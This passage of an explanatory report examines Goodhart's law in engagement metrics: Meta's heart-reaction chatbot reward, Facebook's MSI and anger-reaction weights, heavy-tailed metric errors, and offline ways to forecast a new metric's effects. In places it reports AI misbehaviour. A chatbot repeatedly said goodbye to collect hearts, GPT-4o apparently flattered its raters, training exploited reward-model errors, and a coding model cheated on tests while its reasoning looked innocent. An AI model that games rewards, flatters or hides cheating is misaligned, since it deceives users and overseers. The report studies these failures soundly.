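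| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores, which come from tests outside the live trial, fell even though the stated weight on helpfulness never changed. Han and colleagues attribute this to a fixed optimisation budget, part of which now goes to the new reward. They trained each reward on its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores for each answer, so the correlation formula does not apply directly, but the outcome is similar. Safety scores fell too. People rarely give a heart to a refusal, even when refusing is right, and the researchers found a negative correlation between the Love and safety rewards.

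The goodbyes arose because users tend to add a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, which made messages containing "bye" twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on Love reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original, and the one with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. Only about one in a thousand of the original's responses got a heart, so a 28 per cent gain meant roughly three more hearts per 10,000 responses.

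Han and colleagues found the lower weight by trying several, and chose it as the better balance. For future work, they suggest a conditional reward that would count predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high. That should still allow a goodbye where the user expects one.

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a later paper from Meta, describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot that the company trained mainly to be engaging. The twelfth version's answers beat those of the previous version 70.7 per cent of the time according to a reward model trained on users' conversations, but only 43.7 per cent of the time according to one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, the number of people engaging barely changed and the amount of engagement per active user fell by 2.9 per cent. The team took the gap between the two reward models as a sign that training had exploited errors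 in the first. It now treats any such gap as a warning and aims to keep win rates below 65 per cent. The next three versions raised engagement again.

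## What happens when a wellbeing measure becomes a target

A heart from a user was a fairly good sign of a good answer until Meta trained chatbots to collect hearts, and the chatbots began saying goodbye too often. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

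Selection is one of two mechanisms behind the law. Every metric overrates some options, and an optimiser that searches for high scores will find those as well as the good ones. This happens even if nobody outside the company knows about the metric and the posts stay the same. The toy feed whose wellbeing metric also counted arguments went wrong this way.

The other mechanism is that people who benefit from high scores change their behaviour to get them, so a metric that was accurate about the old posts may be wrong about the new ones. With a chatbot, training changes the model itself, which may be how GPT-4o came to flatter the users who rated it. A more accurate metric reduces the harm from selection, but it may protect less well against changes in behaviour, because people will look for its remaining errors.

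### Four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants, which the table groups by mechanism. The examples use a hypothetical feed that treats comments as a proxy for wellbeing.

| Mechanism | Variant | Why the metric fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Regressional | A high score is partly noise | A post gets many comments because it appeared on a quiet day |
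| Selection | Extremal | The link between metric and goal is different at extreme values | Twenty comments usually mean a friendly chat, but 20,000 usually mean a fight |
| Behaviour | Causal | The company raises the metric in a way that does nothing for the goal | The app prompts people to comment, but they feel no closer to their friends |
| Behaviour | Adversarial | People with other aims exploit the metric | A publisher writes posts to start arguments |

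*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional variant with a basketball team that picks players by height alone. This variant is the easiest to deal with, because a system's designers can estimate how much of a high score is luck and lower the score to match. This correction improves a ranking only when some scores are noisier than others, because lowering every score by the same proportion leaves the order unchanged. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, since data on ordinary posts may contain no sign of it.

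Facebook has seen something like both the extremal and adversarial variants. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal analysis of posts with very high reach, especially the top 1 or 2 per cent. Users were less likely than average to call these posts good for the world and more likely to call them bad for it. In 2019 the company found that people outside the United States, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular pages and groups for African Americans, Christians and Native Americans. Their main tactic was to repost copied material that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

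The causal variant can also arise through selection. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to score answers may learn to favour length. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), selecting the answers that score highly would then produce longer answers that are no better, much as in the regressional variant. The paper also warns that its results may not hold once models can actively manipulate the proxy, which the models it tested were thought unable to do. The coding model described earlier, which cheated on tests while its reasoning looked innocent, suggests that later models can.

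### Thin and heavy tails

How much harm selection does depends on how often the metric is extremely wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, start from a simple sum:

metric = goal + error

They mostly assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. The thickness of the error distribution's *tail*, the part far from the average, then becomes important. Very large errors almost never happen when the tail is thin, as in a bell curve, but when it is heavy they are rare yet common enough to matter.

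Suppose two metrics rate the same million posts, whose true effects on wellbeing follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation (SD) of 1. The thin-tailed metric has a small error on every post, and these errors follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.5. The heavy-tailed metric has no error on 999 posts in every 1,000 and rates the remaining one 15.8 too high. Its errors also have an SD of 0.5, so both metrics have a correlation of 0.89 with wellbeing. The table gives the average wellbeing effect of the posts each metric selects.

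| Posts selected | Perfect metric | Thin-tailed metric | Heavy-tailed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.57 | 1.74 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 2.38 | 2.43 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 3.01 | 0 |

The heavy-tailed metric is the better of the two until selection becomes very strict, and then it fails completely. The top 0.1 per cent of posts by this metric are all overrated, and are no better for wellbeing than posts chosen at random. A feed that shows the ten highest-scoring posts out of 10,000 is showing this top 0.1 per cent. A team that had checked the metric on all posts, or even on the top 1 per cent, would have had no reason to expect this failure.

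Real errors come in many sizes, so the decline is usually more gradual. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a goal that varies between 0 and 1, measured with errors that follow a power law, which means that large errors become rare only slowly as their size increases. As selection gets stricter, the average value of the goal among the selected options rises, then drops sharply to the level that random selection would give. They call this a strong Goodhart's law, because among the top options a higher score goes with a lower value of the goal. When the errors follow an exponential distribution, which makes large errors rarer, the average rises and then levels off.

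When wellbeing and the metric's error both follow bell curves, selecting more strictly on the metric keeps raising wellbeing, even though the metric becomes less informative about the options that remain. In the thin-tailed example, the metric's correlation with wellbeing is 0.89 across all posts but about 0.53 within the top 1 per cent. A weak correlation among the best-scoring posts therefore does not show that further selection is useless.

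For heavy-tailed errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rough limit on how strictly to select. If the correlation between metric and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. A correlation of 0.9 would allow selecting about the top 48 per cent, and one of 0.99 the top 14 per cent. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. This limit is very cautious, and the real one depends on how the goal and the error are distributed. In another of their cases, where the goal is also heavy-tailed, the harm appears only when selecting about one option in four million. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the metric works better and better as selection gets stricter.

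Facebook's ranking scores had an extremely heavy tail. *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reported from internal documents that an average post scored a few hundred. In 2019, a data scientist found that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts could reach a billion. It is hard to believe that any post was millions of times more valuable to its readers than the average one. Facebook demoted suspect posts by halving their scores, but this didn't work for the highest-scoring posts because half a billion was still enough to put a post at the top of the feed.

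One remedy is to cap the metric. If the company in the example treats every score above 2.5 as 2.5 and picks at random among the ties, the average for the top 0.1 per cent rises from 0 to 2.43. The company gives up the chance of finding the very best posts, but most of the posts it picks are good. Facebook did something similar after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, capping the weight on live video at 60. The weight had gone as high as 600 and, according to a company document, had helped several low-quality videos spread extremely fast.

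### When bad posts attract the biggest errors

The assumption that a metric's errors are unrelated to the goal is doubtful for a metric based on comments, because an argument can lower wellbeing while attracting comments. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption.

They first take the case where goal and error both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error. The goal then keeps rising as selection gets stricter, whatever the relationship between the two. They call this *benign*, because the metric becomes less informative but the goal still reaches its maximum. If *a* is the variance (the square of the SD) of the goal, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, which is negative when worse posts get larger errors, the average goal among options that score above a high threshold *m* is roughly:

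*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

With *a* = 1, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0, the goal rises by 0.8 for each extra point on the threshold. The condition that the goal must vary more than the error is important, because with *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the goal falls by 0.25 for each extra point, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail. Such a metric would be negatively correlated with wellbeing from the start, but a company could find this out only by measuring wellbeing for individual posts.

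Their other case has a thin-tailed goal that cannot fall below zero and heavy-tailed errors that tend to be largest for the worst options. Strict selection then drives the goal down to zero. When the errors were unrelated to the goal, the worst outcome in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples was the same as choosing at random, so whether selection wastes effort or does serious harm depends on how the errors relate to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang had also constructed an extreme case of this kind, in which the goal has no floor and falls without limit.

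Majka and El-Mhamdi report that in their example, surprisingly, the goal falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail. But their comparison holds the threshold fixed, and fewer options pass a given threshold when the tail is thinner. If we instead fix the share of options selected, as when a feed has a fixed number of places to fill, their formulas imply that the thickness of the tail eventually makes no difference to how fast the goal falls.

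### Stopping before the metric fails

If optimisation improves a outcome at first and then makes it worse, the obvious response is to stop before the decline. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) worked out when to stop training agents in small artificial environments, such as a grid with a cliff along one edge. The true reward rose and then dropped in 19.3 per cent of their experiments.

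The proposed explanation is geometric. Early in training, the agent can change its behaviour in whatever direction raises the proxy fastest, which usually helps the true goal too. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to change direction. After each change, the proxy rises more slowly, and the agent may move away from the true goal.

Their stopping rule requires an estimate of how far the proxy could differ from the true reward, expressed as an angle, with 0 meaning that both rank all policies in the same order. Training stops when the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below the sine of that angle times the fastest possible gain. At 30 degrees, whose sine is 0.5, training stops when the gain falls below half the maximum rate. The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but on average it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the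 environment. Nobody knows the angle for wellbeing, and if the estimate is too small, the rule may give no protection.

Trainers also limit optimisation by penalising a language model for moving away from its original behaviour. In 2024 Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty can fail when errors have a heavy tail, according to Majka and El-Mhamdi's summary. In that case, there is always some policy with an enormous proxy reward, a small penalty and a low true reward. For example, a model could behave normally almost all the time but greatly raise its average score by very occasionally giving an answer that the metric wildly overrates. Meta keeps a new chatbot's win rate below 65 per cent, which is a cruder form of early stopping but at least treats a very high score as a warning.

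Stopping rules and caps are also less useful when the system changes the people it serves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever it has already shown. They chose between 100,000 versions of the recommender using a metric that underestimated how easily the user's tastes would shift. The metric had a high correlation with the goal, 0.8, but the version that scored highest on it achieved only 986 on the goal, while the best version achieved 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the simulation as suggestive, not as compelling evidence about real systems. Still, it shows why testing on past data can mislead, since past data cannot include tastes that the new system has yet to create.

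### How Facebook turned wellbeing into a ranking term

Facebook's "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, is the best-documented case of a wellbeing proxy becoming a target. Stray reconstructed the steps from public statements:

1. **Research.** In December 2017 two Facebook researchers, Ginsberg and Burke, summarised studies which suggested that interacting with people you care about can be good for wellbeing, while passive scrolling may make you feel worse.
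2. **Team goal.** In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that product teams would stop aiming to help people find relevant content and aim for meaningful social interactions.
3. **Survey.** Facebook told investors that it asked a panel of thousands of people what was the most meaningful content they had seen.
4. **Prediction.** A model used people's past behaviour and the content of a post to predict whether it would lead to such an interaction.
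5. **Ranking term.** The feed's formula gave a higher place to posts with higher predictions.

Only the first step concerns wellbeing itself. Its effects occur mostly outside Facebook, so the system had no data that could correct the later steps if the proxy was wrong.

The public account also leaves out how Facebook weighted different interactions. Much of this is in internal documents disclosed by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. According to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, staff had little more than a month to choose the weights. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback were meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how, and many put little value on having their posts reshared. Staff also used experiments, in which some posts were given extra likes or comments, to predict how many more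 posts people would write. The weights therefore partly reflected what made people post more, which is a different goal from wellbeing.

The scale for the first half of 2018 gave 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment of about five words was long enough to count as significant. Metz reports that replying to an event invitation earned 15 points, while Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, report 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

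A significant comment between strangers was therefore worth 9 points, so an argument with 50 such comments would score 450. A holiday photo with 100 likes and five significant comments from friends would score 250, if interactions between friends kept their full value. The multiplier gave more weight to interactions between friends, as the survey suggested it should, but a long enough quarrel between strangers could still score higher. Hostile comments also counted as much as kind ones.

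Facebook had a second reason for the change. Hagey and Horwitz report that comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, that people were writing fewer posts of their own, and that staff feared users might eventually leave. Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected time spent to fall. The two motives are compatible, and an employee connected them in a training video: "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them." But they call for different metrics, because any comment helps reverse a fall in comments, whether or not it benefits the user.

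### How publishers and parties responded

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its new ranking rewarded divisive material. One BuzzFeed post, a list of things that "almost all white people" are guilty of saying, had received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's posts on self-care and animals did much worse. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". BuzzFeed had an interest in complaining, since its traffic had dropped by 13 per cent in the first half of the year.

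Facebook's own researchers found some support for the complaint. In an internal memo of November 2018, they reported that links to BuzzFeed articles got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and sites. This is evidence of selection, because it concerns which posts did well. The pattern also gave publishers a reason to change what they wrote, and the researchers predicted that some would make such changes at the expense of their readers' wellbeing.

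Political parties told Facebook that its new algorithm had already changed what they posted. In an internal report of April 2019, researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the algorithm had shifted its posts from 50 to 80 per cent negative. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed to try to avoid such attacks, "but ultimately 'you use what works'". The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India.

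These reports are good evidence that parties believed negative posts worked better, and parties act on such beliefs, but they are weaker evidence of how much the algorithm changed politics. The Polish figure is one team's estimate of its own posts, and a party that runs nasty campaigns has a motive to blame Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43 per cent in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan independence in the autumn of 2017. But that period began before the ranking change and during a political crisis.

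Outside studies are consistent with this but don't establish the cause. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 report that found the change had pushed up articles on abortion, religion and guns, and that the angry reaction dominated many pages. A 2017 report had already found that hyper-political publishers were especially good at making their readers angry, so the new ranking seems to have strengthened an existing tactic.

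### How the weight on anger fell to zero

Facebook introduced the angry, love, haha, wow and sad reactions in 2016. From 2017 its algorithm counted each one as five likes, because the company reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and signalled stronger feeling. One employee warned that favouring "controversial" posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. Zuckerberg publicly encouraged people to use the angry reaction for things they disliked, which would have led the algorithm to show them more of the same.

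Merrill and Oremus trace the weights through later documents. All are in likes.

| Date | Angry | Love and sad |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Angry reactions were the rarest, with 429 million a week against 63 billion likes and 11 billion loves. At five points each, they would have contributed about 2 billion points a week, compared with 63 billion from likes and 55 billion from loves, so their average influence was small. But in 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that they were much more frequent on political and health misinformation, toxic political posts and low-quality news. A term that is small on average can still matter a great deal for the posts on which it is large.

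The weights took a long time to change partly because anger is not always a bad sign. Some employees argued that it was a core human emotion, or that posts that made people angry might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Other reactions were ambiguous too. Metz describes a 2019 note explaining that people in Myanmar saw "haha" on a serious post as an insult, though it then earned the same points there as everywhere else. Before choosing zero over 0.5 as the final weight for anger, staff also asked the communications team which would be easier to defend in public.

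After Facebook set the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active on Facebook. This is better evidence than the parties' complaints because it follows a specific change to the formula. It also means that, at least on these measures, Facebook could have improved its feed years earlier without losing engagement. In the same round of changes, Facebook stopped counting one-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed because each was worth 15 likes.

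Other fixes met more resistance. One part of the formula, called "downstream MSI", favoured posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In early tests, lowering it for political and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other posts, Zuckerberg was open to testing, but according to her memo, the company would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". By then, a metric that Facebook had introduced as a proxy for wellbeing had become a reason to reject changes meant to protect users.

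### What happened to time, satisfaction and wellbeing

Facebook told investors that updates to its video recommendations and other quality changes in the last quarter of 2017 had reduced time spent by roughly 5 per cent, or 50 million hours a day. Stray takes this as evidence that the company gave its new objective real weight. But the fall came before Facebook announced the new News Feed ranking on 11 January 2018, so it does not measure the effect of the points described above.

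Accounts differ on how the new ranking affected time spent. Hagey and Horwitz report that in tests in August 2018, time on the platform fell, while the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Metz cites a November 2019 note according to which MSI had been "beneficial for most metrics" throughout 2018, including revenue and time spent looking at the News Feed. Both could be true if people spent more time in the feed and less time on other parts of Facebook, such as videos.

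The effects also varied by country and faded. In April 2018 Facebook found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by September it was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. In early 2019 its ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased visits.

As described earlier, the measured benefits for users were slight, with 0.5 per cent more top satisfaction ratings in the holdout test and no difference in general wellbeing. Facebook's data scientists also surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought the quality of their feeds had fallen. This is consistent with the holdout result, because opinions of the feed could have fallen in both groups, for instance through bad publicity or angrier posts.

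The wellbeing result rules out a large average benefit to individual users, but not small effects or harm that also reached the holdout group, such as angrier posts from publishers and parties. The documents contain fairly good evidence that the formula promoted bad content and credible testimony that it changed what publishers and parties wrote, but no direct evidence that it made users' lives better or worse.

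### Facebook's defence and the other readings

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone told Hagey and Horwitz that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that research showed some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This is right, and it limits what can be blamed on MSI, but it does not rule out the narrower charge that the change made things worse. Another spokesperson told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares. The spokesperson also said Facebook had tested three strengths of MSI on some users before launch. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said people will exploit any optimisation in some way and that Facebook had a team to deal with this.

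Critics of the company think the same documents show that wellbeing was a pretext for raising engagement. The worry about falling comments and Zuckerberg's later reluctance to reduce MSI support this. The cut in time spent on video fits less well, unless the company saw it as an investment in keeping users. Brad Parscale, who ran Donald Trump's digital campaign in 2016, suspected instead that "healthy" was a cover word for showing fewer conservative videos. James Barnes, a former employee, thought Facebook had sincerely hoped to bring people closer together, but that the platform had become too complex for the company to foresee how the change might backfire. Barnes's explanation requires the fewest assumptions and is compatible with a commercial motive.

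### Evidence from the courts

Court cases since 2025 have added evidence about Meta's priorities and about what became of the idea behind MSI. At the Los Angeles trial over whether Instagram is addictive, jurors saw Zuckerberg's email about increasing time spent by 12 per cent. Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) dates the email to 2015 and describes the increase as his goal for 2016, two years before he announced that he expected time spent to fall. In August 2026 the former employee Arturo Béjar testified at another trial, in Oakland, that the company's culture put user numbers ahead of child safety (Ruwitch, *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta*, 2026). The email and the testimony support the view that engagement was a strong motive, but neither concerns the effects of the 2018 ranking.

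The Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against Meta, which Meta won, is more informative about the feed itself. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) found that only 17 per cent of Americans' time on Facebook, and 7 per cent on Instagram, now goes to viewing content from friends. They spend most of their time on video, and the apps have shifted mainly to short clips from strangers, recommended by an algorithm. That is close to the passive viewing that Facebook set out to reduce in 2018. The court attributed the shift to several causes, including the spread of smartphones, faster and cheaper mobile data, and people's move to sharing with friends in private messages, so the News Feed formula was at most one of several influences.

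The judge also considered surveys in which users' opinion of Meta had fallen. According to Hogan Lovells' *Federal judge says Meta is not a monopoly*, he attributed the fall to increasingly negative news coverage and did not accept it as proof that the apps had become worse. A company that targeted such a survey score could therefore raise it through better publicity, without changing the product.

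Facebook introduced MSI partly to get people to post more of their own content, but in one experiment discussed at the trial, the score fell when people shared more original content to their feeds. Time spent and visits fell too, according to Feiner, who covered the case for The Verge and describes the test from a 2021 Facebook presentation. Matheson, for the FTC, argued that this would be bad for Facebook because people who see all their friends' posts and don't come back see fewer advertisements. Alison, a Facebook executive, suggested that users might have missed content they cared about even more, such as posts from a support group. The results don't show whose interpretation is right.

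## Forecasting the effects of a new metric before anyone uses the system

Facebook discovered many of the effects of its new weights only after releasing them. A company can discover some effects before any user sees the new system by using saved data, simulations and small training runs.

### Sweeping the weight

The easiest way to forecast the effects of a new metric is to rank old posts again. The platform saves the pool of candidate posts, and its predictions about them, for each visit in a sample. An engineer then adds the new metric to the ranking formula with a weight of zero, raises the weight in small steps, and records what the feed would have contained at each step. This sweep covers the whole range of weights tested, whereas the gradient rule covers only weights near zero.

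Suppose a feed has room for two of these six posts. The new metric is the user's predicted answer, from 0 to 10, to a survey question about whether the post was worth their time.

| Post | Predicted engagement | Predicted survey answer |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrel about parking | 10 | 0 |
| Celebrity clip | 9 | 2 |
| Sister's photo | 8 | 5 |
| Friend's new job | 7 | 6 |
| First-aid guide | 3 | 9 |
| Pension explainer | 2 | 10 |

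The score is engagement plus the weight times the survey answer. The last column below shows the number of posts from family and friends, which the objective leaves out.

| Weight | Posts shown | Engagement | Survey | Family and friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Quarrel, celebrity clip | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | Quarrel, sister's photo | 18 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | Sister's photo, friend's job | 15 | 11 | 2 |
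| 1.3 | Friend's job, pension explainer | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| 1.6 | First-aid guide, pension explainer | 5 | 19 | 0 |

A team that compared only weights of 0 and 1.6 would conclude that the metric has no effect on how much people see of their friends, while a team that stopped at 0.8 would conclude that it leads people to see more of them.

A full sweep does the same for thousands of visits:

1. For a random sample of visits, save every candidate post and every prediction, including those for posts that users never saw.
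2. List the goals to watch, including goals outside the objective, and choose a metric for each.
3. Set the new weight to zero and check that the ranking reproduces the current feed.
4. Raise the weight in small steps. At each step, rank every pool again and record the average of every metric, both overall and for important groups of users.
5. Plot each metric against the weight, and add more steps wherever a line bends or jumps.
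6. Read some of the feeds on either side of each bend.

For the second step, Stray and colleagues provide a useful starting list of values, with example indicators for each. They merged four earlier lists and refined the result with about 40 members of the non-profit Partnership on AI.

A sweep is only as accurate as the predictions it uses. If the survey model overrates some posts, a higher weight on its predictions will select more of them, and the feed's predicted score will rise even if the feed is no better. Comparing the results with those of a second model trained on different data can reveal some of these errors. The forecast also depends on people reacting to each post as they did before and on authors continuing to write the same posts.

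### Replaying the log

A log of past visits contains real reactions, but only to posts the old system showed. Engineers can still use the log to evaluate a new ranking if they count some visits more heavily than others.

Suppose each visit has one place to fill. The old system shows post *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and the new one would show it with probability *q*(*a*). Let *r*(*a*) be the share of people who say the post was worth their time. The value of the new system is its average response:

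value = Σ *q*(*a*) × *r*(*a*)

Multiplying and dividing each term by *p*(*a*) changes nothing:

value = Σ *p*(*a*) × [*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*)] × *r*(*a*)

This is an average over posts chosen with the old system's probabilities, which is how the posts in the log came to be there. With *n* logged visits, the estimate is therefore:

estimate = (1/*n*) × Σ (*q*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) × *r*ᵢ

Here *r*ᵢ is one user's answer, 1 for yes and 0 for no. If the new system would show a post five times as often as the old one, each logged reaction to that post counts five times. Statisticians call this weighting inverse-probability weighting, and Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson introduced it for sample surveys in 1952.

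| Visit | Post shown | *p* | *q* | *q*/*p* | Answer | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quarrel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Quarrel | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | Sister's photo | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | First-aid guide | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The contributions add up to 6.2, so the estimate is 1.55, which is impossible for a share of people. If the fourth person had answered no, the estimate would have been 0.30. The method is right on average, but with so few visits a single answer can change the result a lot.

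Suppose the true shares of yes answers are 0.4 for the quarrel, 0.8 for the photo and 0.9 for the guide. Then the old system's value is 0.61 and the new system's is 0.81. With 10,000 visits, the estimate typically misses 0.81 by about 0.014. But if the old system showed the guide only once in a thousand visits, and the quarrel more often to make up the difference, each reaction to the guide would count 500 times and the typical error would be 0.15. The company would need nearly 120 times as many visits to regain the original precision.

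If the old system never showed the guide, the estimate leaves out the guide's share of the value and settles at 0.36, however long the log is. Engineers can detect this by averaging the ratios *q*/*p*, which should come to about 1. Here the average is 0.5, so the log covers only half of what the new system would show.

Engineers usually cap huge ratios. With a cap of 2 in the original example, the estimate becomes steadier but settles at 0.54, below the old system's 0.61, so the company would reject a better ranking. Capping lowers the estimate for any system that shows people things they have rarely seen, and a new metric is often meant to do exactly that. Engineers can instead predict the response to every post with a model and use the log to correct the model's errors. The log has little data on rarely shown posts, so the forecast for those posts again depends on the model.

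The method works well, but the company has to add some randomness to what it shows before it collects the log. An ordinary feed always shows the post with the highest score, so *p* is 1 for that post and 0 for all others. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li et al., 2011) used a log in which Yahoo had chosen front-page stories at random for some visitors, so every story had a known and reasonable chance of appearing. The paper's offline estimates agreed well with live tests.

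This method suits clicks because each click follows from one display. Wellbeing over a month depends on everything the user saw, so estimating it means multiplying the ratios for all the visits. If each of 30 visits has a ratio of 1.2, the ratio for the month is about 237, and a few users will dominate the estimate. The log also contains no posts that authors would write only in response to the new ranking.

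### Simulating users and creators

Simulations can include publishers' responses to a new ranking, but someone has to specify what those responses are. Suppose 10 per cent of posts are angry, and a new ranking gives an angry post 10 per cent more views than a calm one. Publishers notice, and the ratio of angry posts to calm ones grows by 10 per cent a month. After 20 months the ratio is 6.7 times as high (1.1²⁰), and 43 per cent of posts are angry. If publishers respond half as strongly, so that the ratio grows by 5 per cent a month, 23 per cent of posts are angry. A sweep or a replayed log would leave the share at 10 per cent. It is right to include the response, but the forecast then depends on how strongly publishers respond, which few platforms have measured.

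Some researchers now use language models in place of such rules. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg gave language-model agents personas based on respondents to an American election survey and let them post, repost and follow one another on a simple platform. Three familiar patterns appeared even without an elaborate ranking algorithm: partisan echo chambers formed, a few users got most of the attention, and the most partisan users gained extra reach. They then tried six changes, including a chronological feed and a "bridging" ranking that favours posts likely to promote understanding between opponents. The improvements were modest, and some outcomes got worse. The chronological feed, for example, spread attention more evenly but increased the advantage of extreme content.

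Results from field experiments match the simulation's forecasts only loosely. The small drop in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge fits the forecast of modest gains. Facebook's chronological feeds in 2020 contained more untrustworthy posts, as one might expect from the simulation, but fewer uncivil ones. The simulation measured who followed and reposted whom across a whole network, whereas the experiments measured what individuals felt, saw and did, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Reproducing familiar patterns is also weaker evidence than predicting the effect of a change, since many models could produce the same echo chambers.

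Language models do better at forecasting the results of short surveys. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects. That is impressive, but the correlation can be high even if every predicted effect is twice as large as it should be, and a company setting a weight needs to know the size of the effect. The experiments also measured survey answers, not how people changed over months of using a product.

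Simulated users are least informative about wellbeing. A company can ask a simulated user how satisfied it is with its life, but the answer reflects what people who fit its persona tend to write. The simulated user doesn't sleep or have friends, so using the system can't make it lose sleep or neglect friendships.

### Previewing a language model's trade-offs

Engineers can re-rank saved posts in minutes, but they normally have to retrain a language model to see how it behaves under new reward weights.

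Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, propose a method called PRISM, which postpones the choice of weights until after training. It trains a separate branch of the model for each reward, plus one negative branch that learns the ways an answer can fail on any of them. All the branches share one underlying model and differ only in a short learned prefix placed before the prompt. When the model writes, each branch gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and the system combines them:

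combined logit = Σ (weight × logit from each reward's branch) − γ × (logit from the negative branch)

The helpfulness and safety weights, minus the negative branch's weight γ, must add up to 1. Suppose the next word is either "Sure" or "Sorry". The helpfulness branch scores "Sure" 2 points higher than "Sorry", the safety branch scores it 1 point lower, and the negative branch, which has learned to comply with harmful requests, scores it 2 points higher. With weights of 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.30 on safety, and γ at 0.05, "Sure" leads by 1.5 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 1.1 points, so its probability is 75 per cent. Swapping the helpfulness and safety weights reduces this to 44 per cent without further training.

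Liang and colleagues tested this with three rewards in a tool-use task. They gave one reward a weight of 0.55 and the other two 0.25 each, then rotated the weights. Correctness and correct formatting were each highest when their own reward had the large weight, at 31.5 and 98.1 per cent respectively, and responses were longest when the length reward had it. This is a useful check, though it covers only three settings, all far from the extremes.

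The method also held up well against ordinary training. On science questions, an overall score combined correct format, correct answers and answers that were correct in both respects:

| Model | Best other method | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 45.0 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.3 | 65.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 69.3 |

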